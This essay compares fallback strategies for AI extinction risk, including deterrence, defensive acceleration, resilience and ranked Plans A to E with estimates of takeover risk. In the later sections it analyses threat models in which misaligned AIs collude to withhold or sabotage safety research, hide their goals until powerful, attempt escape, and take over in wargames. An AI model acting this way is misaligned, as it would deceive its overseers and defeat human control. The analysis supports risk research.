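Deterrence can reach developers in countries that would never sign a treaty, as long as a rival can find and disrupt their data centres. It is much less useful against small or hidden projects, and rival states may overlook companies that seem to seek profit instead of power. Mutually assured compute destruction would cover only the countries in the deal and the chips they had placed at risk.

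States can start making threats now, without waiting for a legislature or an agency. A national project would take longer to organise, and mutually assured compute destruction would first need a treaty. But states have to recognise the danger before superintelligence exists, and the signs may be ambiguous until very late.

Sabotage can stop even an unwilling superpower, at least for a while, which no company promise, lawsuit or agency could do. But it could lead to a nuclear war, which might kill a large share of the people the sabotage was meant to protect.

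Deterrence lasts only while each side can see and attack the other's projects, and countries under threat would try to hide and protect theirs. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope it will hold for "some years", until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. A national project would have to slow its rivals for as long as the safety work took, which could require repeated attacks over a decade.

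## Preparing society to withstand advanced AI

The fallbacks discussed so far aim to restrain whoever is building dangerous AI. Another approach would mostly leave developers alone and make everyone else harder to harm. For example, cleaner indoor air and hospital software with fewer flaws would protect people regardless of who built the AI behind an attack.

### Defensive acceleration

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. He adds that no central authority should control these technologies. The name is short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

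The argument against central control is that the central authority may itself be the danger. Buterin's example is Covid, which may have come from risky virus research that several governments funded. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of a disastrous superintelligence, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules. If attack stays easier than defence, people will also keep turning to a protector, who may then take permanent control.

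Critics in AI safety replied that this would work if superintelligence were 50 years away, but it may be only a few. Buterin found this the most convincing objection and suggested two stopgaps. The first is liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks. The second, if liability wasn't enough, is a pause built into industrial AI chips, which would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permission every week. The aim would be to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. So even a leading advocate of defence wants a pause in reserve, and it would need much the same chip rules as a compute limit.

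### Societal adaptation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) applies to AI the distinction climate policy makes between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world. It mainly argues that controlling developers gets harder as training gets cheaper. The computing power to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, another company said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that. Rules for everyone able to build a model of a given ability would eventually have to include individuals.

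They divide adaptation into three kinds, according to when it interrupts the harm:

| | Terrorists hack a power grid | Institutions hand major decisions to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance: make the harmful use less likely | Detect intruders early; prosecute attackers across borders | Limit automation in high-stakes roles until the systems have proved trustworthy |
| Defence: reduce the first harm | Use AI to find and patch flaws | Require human approval; audit decisions; protect whistleblowers |
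| Remedy: reduce the later damage | Keep backup power; rehearse repairs | Remove harmful AI systems from their roles |

The right-hand column describes a gradual loss of control in which nobody intends any harm. The column's last remedy works only while people still have the power to remove the AI. Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations, without claiming that each would work. They want adaptation to complement limits on AI, not replace them. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) builds on their work with a method for measuring how well a society could cope.

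### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that restricting AI can make people less safe. They criticise "nonproliferation", policies that limit who can get powerful AI. Such policies depend on a few chokepoints and fail if someone leaks a model or finds a cheaper way to train one. These policies also leave more of the economy relying on the same few models, so one flaw could affect everyone, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

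Most of the alternatives they recommend would be useful however AI develops. These include early warning systems, more technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers. They also favour releasing open models and spreading oversight among several regulators, but admit that these two steps might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would take them cautiously and be ready to change course.

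*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, updates the argument for resilience. It estimates that restrictions keep a dangerous ability out of general circulation for a few months at most, and argues that governments should use those months to prepare. It also accepts that resilience requires governments to pass laws, find money and coordinate many agencies, which the United States does badly. Cities, companies and charities can do some of the work without Congress, but resilience on a national scale is only a partial fallback if Congress doesn't legislate.

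### A worked case: an engineered pandemic

A disease dies out if each infected person passes it to fewer than one other person on average. R0 is that average when nobody is immune or taking precautions. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) estimates that filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light might reduce transmission fourfold, and that tests that tell people within hours that they are infected might reduce it threefold. Strengthening the immune system of the airways might reduce it by a further factor of 1.5.

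If the effects multiply, the total is 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20 and says this would stop even measles, which has an R0 of about 12 to 18. That is true at the top of the range but not at the bottom:

| Defences | Measles-like disease (R0 of 15) | Disease like the original Covid strain (R0 of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 3 |
| All three, everywhere (divide by 18) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
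| Low end of Buterin's range (divide by 10) | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Clean air in only half the places where people infect each other (divide by 7.2) | 2.1 | 0.4 |

In the last row, clean air cuts transmission by a factor of only 1.6 instead of 4, because half of transmission is unaffected. Patchy defences could still stop something like the first Covid strain, but stopping a very infectious disease would require defences almost everywhere. Buterin doesn't estimate the cost, which would fall mainly on governments and building owners, not on AI companies.

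Other measures would make an attack harder to carry out. Narayanan and Kapoor want suppliers to screen orders for synthetic biology products more carefully and governments to track access to dangerous materials. These steps would be much quicker than refitting buildings and would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

### Attack and repair in cybersecurity

Defenders against hacking have to fix flaws before attackers use them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws faster than any human. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more from them because they had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help defenders too, though with some disruption, and they worry about hospitals, schools and power grids that can't defend themselves well.

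Defenders may not have much time to fix software flaws that AI can find. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of software flaws unknown to the developers, many of them critical. Narayanan and Kapoor say openly downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, so attackers could soon use them to find the same flaws.

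If a model found 3,000 software flaws and attackers had an equally good model three months later, maintainers would have to fix about 1,000 flaws a month to stay ahead, and users would still have to install the fixes. Narayanan and Kapoor consider security programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing important but insufficient. They want AI-assisted security testing to reach schools, hospitals and small businesses too. They give no cost estimate, but expect this to be far less of a burden than strictly limiting who can have powerful AI.

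Buterin accepts that attackers would find many flaws if they alone had the best tools, but he expects defenders to win in the long run because developers will use AI to check their code before releasing it. He admits this is more optimistic than the usual view among security experts. His prediction is plausible for new software, but hospitals will be running old software for years.

### Radical Optionality

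Governments could also prepare to regulate AI without regulating it yet, a strategy Winter and Bullock call "radical optionality." They argue that AI may transform society within ten years, in ways nobody can predict, and that governments would then need to oversee it. Building the ability to do so takes years, so they want governments to start now and spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on it, while avoiding rules that would slow innovation.

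Many of the steps could begin without a new federal statute:

| Step | Does it need a new federal statute? |
|---|---|
| Share safety information between agencies and with allies | Mostly not |
| Write voluntary security standards and build them into government contracts | No |
| Test models with the developers' consent | No, but Congress would have to fund a much larger testing centre |
| Hire more AI experts | Partly; agencies can use existing powers, but higher pay may need Congress |
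| Make developers report on their models | Disputed; Biden relied on the Defense Production Act |
| Require outside audits | Almost certainly |
| Protect whistleblowers nationwide | Yes |
| Avoid a broad ban on state AI laws | No; Congress only has to refrain from passing one |

None of these steps would stop a training run. Winter and Bullock leave out wider emergency powers because a government could use them to punish its opponents or entrench itself. They also think a treaty banning frontier development would be bad policy, though they argue that people who want one should support these steps in the meantime.

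That is reasonable, since a government with good information and expert staff would carry out almost any later policy better. But the plan reduces extinction risk only if officials recognise the danger in time and can get the power to act on it. If a model hid its goals, they might never see a clear sign of danger. And if building that capacity takes years, it may not be ready by 2027, when Lifland and colleagues expect AI to match the best human AI researchers.

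### The case that no Plan B is needed

Some people think the risk of extinction needs no special plan. Yann LeCun dismisses the danger, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Winter and Bullock describe the libertarian writer Adam Thierer as favouring "permissionless innovation", with government mainly enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that extreme risks are possible but gives priority to more urgent harms. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* say of catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track."

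Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for this approach. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations have to change before they can use a new technology well. Factories took nearly 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity, since owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. They also argue that the danger comes from an AI's power rather than its intelligence, and that people decide how much power to give it. In their view, people would stop using a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly, long before anyone let it run a company. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem and catastrophic misalignment as "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero.

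They also argue on principle that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject, and that estimates of extinction risk are such beliefs because they rest on personal judgement.

Slow adoption is good evidence about jobs but weaker evidence about loss of control. An AI company can use a new model for its own research before the rest of the economy adopts it. The test of trust also works less well for a model that pretends to behave well until it has enough power to stop.

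### Whether resilience reaches loss of control

People who expect superintelligence soon doubt that any of these defences would hold. *The Problem* sets out MIRI's view that extinction is the default outcome unless governments halt development. The researcher Abram Demski argues, in the discussion under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), that a superintelligence would probably find a better attack than any people had prepared for. MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, doubts that people would build the defences in time, since even Covid didn't lead to massive investment in them.

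Demski also points out that the most advanced defences would come from AI. If the leading systems were misaligned and working together, they could withhold the defences that mattered or build them badly. Tom Davidson, another researcher, suggests that a company could check for this by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and having human experts draw up their own list. An excellent idea missing from the AI's list would be a warning sign. Kokotajlo replies that the AI could run plenty of impressive projects and leave out only those that would stop it, and that the staff would never agree on whether this was sabotage.

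Buterin answers that in such scenarios the leading AI gains enormous new powers while everyone else's defences do not improve. If the strongest AI could cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could install filters and sensors in buildings. Defenders also wouldn't have to win outright, because an AI already in a comfortable position might not attack if it had a good chance of failing. Buterin lists three conditions for this to work: local control of physical security, defences that the AI can't hack, and a public that the AI hasn't talked out of defending itself.

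Physical limits also help the defenders, because weapons need materials, equipment and practical skill. Davidson thinks a six-month lag behind the leading AI might not matter when building things takes years. Kokotajlo thinks that lag would probably be fatal, and expects that a company would fall more than three months behind just by taking the time to make its AI trustworthy.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether defenders would have a trustworthy AI nearly as capable as the one attacking them. Buterin concedes that defence becomes unrealistic once one developer gets far ahead, and he still wants to slow superintelligence down. Resilience is more promising against earlier, clumsier systems. If a weak misaligned model tried to break out and failed, people would survive and have evidence of the danger.

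### How resilience does on the four tests

Resilience has unusually wide coverage because a good defence works against AI from any developer, including developers that inspectors have not found. But defences protect only those who install them, and poorer countries and small organisations may not have them.

Some of the work can start immediately, and a programmer can sometimes fix a software flaw within hours. Refitting the world's buildings or creating a capable regulator would take years, so the strongest defences may arrive after the AI systems they are meant to withstand.

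Defences can't force a developer to stop, and many who favour them don't think a proposal should have to. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather target the people who cause harm than restrict companies whose tools someone might misuse. Buterin is closer to accepting that requirement, since the chip pause he describes would stop unwilling developers.

Air filters and secure software remain in place after a president leaves office or a treaty collapses, though defenders have to keep improving them as attackers improve. But the duration test also requires a halt to last until someone has shown that the next system is safe. Winter and Bullock call the strictest version of that rule "simply bad policy" because it doesn't account for the harm that regulation itself can do.

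## How much risk is estimated to remain under each plan

A few researchers have estimated how much risk would remain under whole plans, which combine several measures. Most of their figures are for takeover risk, which includes takeovers that people survive. The chance of extinction is therefore lower, though nobody knows by how much.

### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) ordered five plans by how much political will they need. More political will allows more time for safety work, from about ten years under Plan A to almost none under Plan E.

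Greenblatt put takeover risk at 7% under Plan A, which involves a strong international agreement, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. Plan D is roughly today's situation, in which a small team inside a company works on the problem with limited computing power. On these figures, moving from Plan D to Plan A would remove more than four-fifths of the risk.

*AI 2040* uses the same letters as Greenblatt for similar plans, but its definition of Plan B is different. Greenblatt defines Plan B by the time the US government gains, while *AI 2040* defines it by the sabotage used to gain that time.

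| Plan | Greenblatt (2025) | *AI 2040* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A | International cooperation buys about ten years | The United States and China agree to a verified slowdown |
| B | The US government secures a lead of one to three years for safety work | The United States sabotages Chinese AI to widen its lead, then spends the lead on safety |
| C+ | No equivalent | US regulation slows companies by at least two months, without sabotage |
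| C | The leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety | The leading company slows down by at least a month, without new regulation |
| D | A small team inside the company does what it can | Companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety |
| E | Almost nobody works on the problem | Companies spend less than 1% on safety |
| S | No equivalent | Governments halt frontier development for at least a few years |

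### The estimates in *AI 2040*

Lifland compared most of these plans in a supplement to *AI 2040*, and *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the results. The time and outcome columns give Lifland's median estimates, assuming somebody attempts the plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of odds from five of the six authors.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that the plan happens |
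|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland estimates a 28% chance of takeover even under Plan A, four times Greenblatt's 2025 estimate. They differ less on how much a treaty would help. Replacing Plan D with Plan A cuts the risk by 38 percentage points in Greenblatt's estimates and 47 in Lifland's.

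All five authors think Plan D is the most likely path. Larsen gives it 50%, Lifland 25%, and the others 28% or 30%.

Avoiding a takeover doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Under Plan A, Lifland's estimates leave a 30% chance that AI doesn't take over but the future still isn't very good, for instance because a dictator controls the AI. The estimated chance of avoiding takeover is five percentage points higher under Plan B than under Plan C+, but the chance of a great future is no higher. A likely reason is that sabotage can start a war and concentrate power, neither of which counts as an AI takeover.

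The extra time explains only part of the differences. Plan C is only about five weeks longer than Plan D, yet its chance of avoiding takeover is 15 percentage points higher. Plan B is at least six months longer than Plan C+, but its chance is only five points higher. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the length of a slowdown is an imperfect guide to its value, which also depends heavily on how much useful safety work people can get from AI during it. A leading company that chooses to slow down would presumably also use its time better than one still racing.

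Lifland's estimates of safety effort differ far more between plans than the takeover figures do. Safety researchers would do about 200 years of work under Plan D and about a million under Plan A, which would also give safety research 200,000 times as much computing power. Lifland still expects the extra work and computing power to remove less than two-thirds of the risk.

The comparison gives no figures for Plan S, although the authors list it first among the plans that might compete with Plan A. Readers therefore can't use the figures to settle the argument between people who want an indefinite halt and people who want a managed slowdown.

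### MIRI's four paths

Researchers at MIRI have ranked plans without giving probabilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates four paths on four dangers, including "lock-in", in which a harmful regime or set of values becomes permanent.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop AI development, then probably use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
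| US National Project: the government races to superintelligence and global control | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: companies make most of the decisions, much as they do now | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage: countries hold each other back, as in MAIM | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

MIRI considers only the halt acceptable. A national project would race to build systems that nobody knows how to control, and MIRI argues in its 2026 summary that even an American victory wouldn't last, because the AI systems would end up with the power. The light-touch path does nothing about loss of control. Sabotage might slow everyone down, but it could lead to war.

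Barnett and Scher say the halt would be hard to implement and is "not a complete strategy", because someone would still have to work out how to build advanced AI safely.

Their ratings assume that countries follow each path, so a "low" rating for the halt doesn't mean a halt is likely. They suggest building the off switch first, because governments could agree that they should be able to stop AI development before agreeing that they need to. Most of that work, such as tracking chips and preparing inspections, would also help with Plan A. The four paths don't include Plan A or Plan C.

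### Which plan to work on

The plan that leaves the least risk may be very hard to bring about, so it isn't necessarily the best one to work on. Lifland's figures show how much easier another plan would have to be to be the better choice.

Suppose campaigners could move 10 percentage points of probability away from Plan D, which leaves a 75% risk of takeover. Plan A leaves 28% and Plan C leaves 60%. The overall risk would fall by:

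- 0.10 × (75 − 28) = 4.7 points if the probability moved to Plan A
- 0.10 × (75 − 60) = 1.5 points if it moved to Plan C

Work on Plan C therefore pays better only if the same effort moves about three times as much probability (4.7 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 3.1).

Raising the odds of Plan C might well be three times as easy as raising the odds of Plan A. Estimates for Plan A range from 3% to 15%, so adding 10 points would mean raising even the highest estimate to 25%. The US and Chinese governments would both have to agree to Plan A. Plan C requires the leaders of one company to accept a slowdown of a month or more, and people who work there may be able to persuade them.

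Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, with AI companies' staff and leaders playing a critical part. Greenblatt's risk estimates also make Plan C look better. Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others, puts takeover risk at about 20% under Plan C and 45% under Plan D. Shifting 10 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan C would then lower the overall risk by 2.5 points. Shifting them to Plan A would lower it by 3.8 points, if the risk under Plan A is still the 7% that Greenblatt estimated in 2025. Working toward Plan C would therefore reduce risk as much as working toward Plan A if probability were only about one and a half times as easy to shift to Plan C.

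Another reason to work on the likelier plans is that making a plan safer reduces overall risk more when that plan is more likely to happen, even if the work doesn't change which plan happens. Suppose a better way of monitoring AI would cut takeover risk by five percentage points under Plan D. If Plan D has a 25–50% chance of happening, overall risk falls by 1.25 to 2.5 points. The same improvement to Plan A, which has a 3–15% chance, would reduce overall risk by 0.15 to 0.75 points. For a safety researcher at an AI company, who has little influence over a treaty, this is a good argument for preparing for Plan D.

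Supporters of Plan A can reply that the odds aren't fixed. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that people in Washington know what is politically possible today but are bad at predicting what will be possible in a few years. A campaign that looks hopeless now could become much easier after a frightening incident. Someone might also refuse to settle for Plan C because, by Lifland's figures, it would still more likely than not end in takeover.

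One plan could also lead to another. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it, which would make Plan C+ a step towards Plan A. On Lifland's figures, moving 10 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan C+ would by itself lower the estimated risk by 2 points. If half of that probability later moved to Plan A, the reduction would be about 3.4 points. This would weaken the case for seeking a treaty without regulating domestically first.

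Someone who shares MIRI's view would reject much of this calculation. If every path that leads to superintelligence soon carries nearly the same high risk, moving from Plan D to Plan C barely reduces that risk, however easy the move is.

### How far the authors disagree

*AI 2040* includes its authors' individual estimates of takeover risk, which differ much less for Plan A than for the alternatives. According to Hamamoto, they run from 19% to 30% under Plan A and from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Kokotajlo) under Plan D. For Plan C, Larsen and Kokotajlo say about 70%, Lifland and Dean about 50%, Halstead about a third and Greenblatt about 20%. The Plan C figures come from a different part of the work, so the conditions may not match exactly.

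Much of this disagreement is about how much a short slowdown would help. Replacing Plan D with Plan C would remove more than half the risk by Greenblatt's estimates, but less than a quarter by Kokotajlo's. People who trust Greenblatt's judgement therefore have a strong reason to press companies to slow down by a few months, while those who trust Kokotajlo's have a much stronger reason to hold out for a treaty.

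Lifland gives two figures for takeover risk under Plan C, about 50% in the main text and 60% in the supplement, and the choice between them changes the result. With the lower figure, moving 10 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan C lowers takeover risk by 2.5 points instead of 1.5. Plan C would then have to be about twice as easy as Plan A instead of three times as easy.

In the July interview, Kokotajlo gave roughly a 15% chance of "total catastrophe" under Plan A, below the lowest of the authors' takeover estimates. These figures may not conflict, since a takeover that people survive might not count as a total catastrophe. The interview also gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, slightly higher than the supplement's 3–15%.

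Greenblatt has since concluded that political will would reduce the risk by less than the 2025 figures implied. If Greenblatt's estimate for Plan A now falls within the estimated range of 19% to 30%, moving 10 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would reduce the risk by at most 2.6 points. Moving them to Plan C would reduce it by about as much, so the risk estimates would give little reason to prefer Plan A, the harder plan.

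### What the estimates rest on

All of these probabilities are personal judgements by a handful of people who know each other's work. Greenblatt also contributed to both sets of figures, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D.

The authors tested each plan by writing it out as a detailed story. They argue that this exposes weaknesses, because many proposals turn out not to work once somebody has to describe how they would succeed. The AI policy commentator Séb Krier objects that a story locks in its assumptions and can look more coherent than it is. Both effects are plausible. The story of Plan B led the authors to take the danger of war seriously, but a reader can finish the story of Plan A believing a deal with China is more likely than the authors think.

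The group's record on nearer events is mixed. In February 2026 it reported that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace that its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted for 2025. It had also expected the leading companies to be three to nine months apart, but the gap was closer to zero to two months. The second error matters for Plan C because a company with a one-month lead has very little time for safety work before it loses that lead. Both were also much easier to predict than a takeover, which has never happened.

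The closest thing to an experiment is a set of about 100 role-playing exercises that Kokotajlo describes in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Players act as governments, companies and AI systems, usually starting a few months before AI research becomes fully automated. In most games they race, and by the end any misaligned AI could easily take over. Leaders often agree to shut everything down after an alarming incident, but usually too late.

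About ten games began with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A. These went much better on average, though a few still ended badly. In roughly two of them, governments limited computing power without finding out how companies used it. Safety research made little progress over several years, then a new administration lifted the limits and misaligned AI took over. This fits the authors' view that governments have to both make a slowdown long and use it well.

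The exercises are stronger evidence about politics than about alignment, because the person playing the AI often decided whether it was misaligned. The better results came from exercises that assumed both governments already wanted a deal, and that assumption is the least certain part of the plan.

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues drew on a far larger group, but its estimates are for the overall risk, not for how much a policy would reduce it. Its median answer was 5%, and the benefit of a treaty depends heavily on the starting level of risk. If Plan D left a 5% risk and Plan A cut it by the same proportion as in Lifland's estimates, moving 10 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the overall risk by about 0.3 points instead of 4.7. The treaty would be just as expensive and intrusive, so someone who puts the risk at 5% could reasonably decide that it wasn't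 worth it.

### The assumptions that matter most

If a few months of careful work were enough to align a superintelligence, Plan C would achieve most of what Plan A does with far less effort. Kokotajlo thinks alignment will take much longer, and doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers alone. But he thinks that under Plan A, a huge number of trustworthy AIs, doing research perhaps 100 times as fast as people, could plausibly finish in a few years.

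**The speed of takeoff.** Lifland's Plan D allows about a year between automated coding and AI that could take over. If that period lasted six years, companies and governments would have much of the time that Plan A is meant to give them, even without a deal. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that the economy could grow by 50% in a single year, as it does in the Plan A scenario. People who expect AI to change the economy slowly will often expect a slower takeoff too, though his objection doesn't directly address takeover.

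The figures for Plan A could instead be too optimistic. Lifland's estimates assume that a plan begins in early 2029, but Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, in which case the dangerous period would begin before the plan did. Kokotajlo wants domestic regulation to start first partly for this reason.

**How long a deal lasts.** A treaty's value depends on whether governments keep it. Suppose a deal that held would leave a 10% risk of takeover, a figure invented for illustration, and one that collapsed would leave the 75% risk estimated for Plan D. With a 20% chance of collapse, the total risk would be 23%. With a 60% chance, it would be 49%, about as high as Lifland's figure for Plan B. A failed deal might leave less risk than Plan D, though, because people would have learned something about safety before it collapsed.

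Kokotajlo thinks the deal is less likely to collapse than to fail because regulators approve a dangerous system they wrongly believe is safe, especially in the first years, before they have much experience. A stable deal would not prevent that mistake. Kokotajlo might still prefer Plan S if governments could keep a deal for decades, but would want a faster plan if a ten-year slowdown meant simply trusting China not to cheat.
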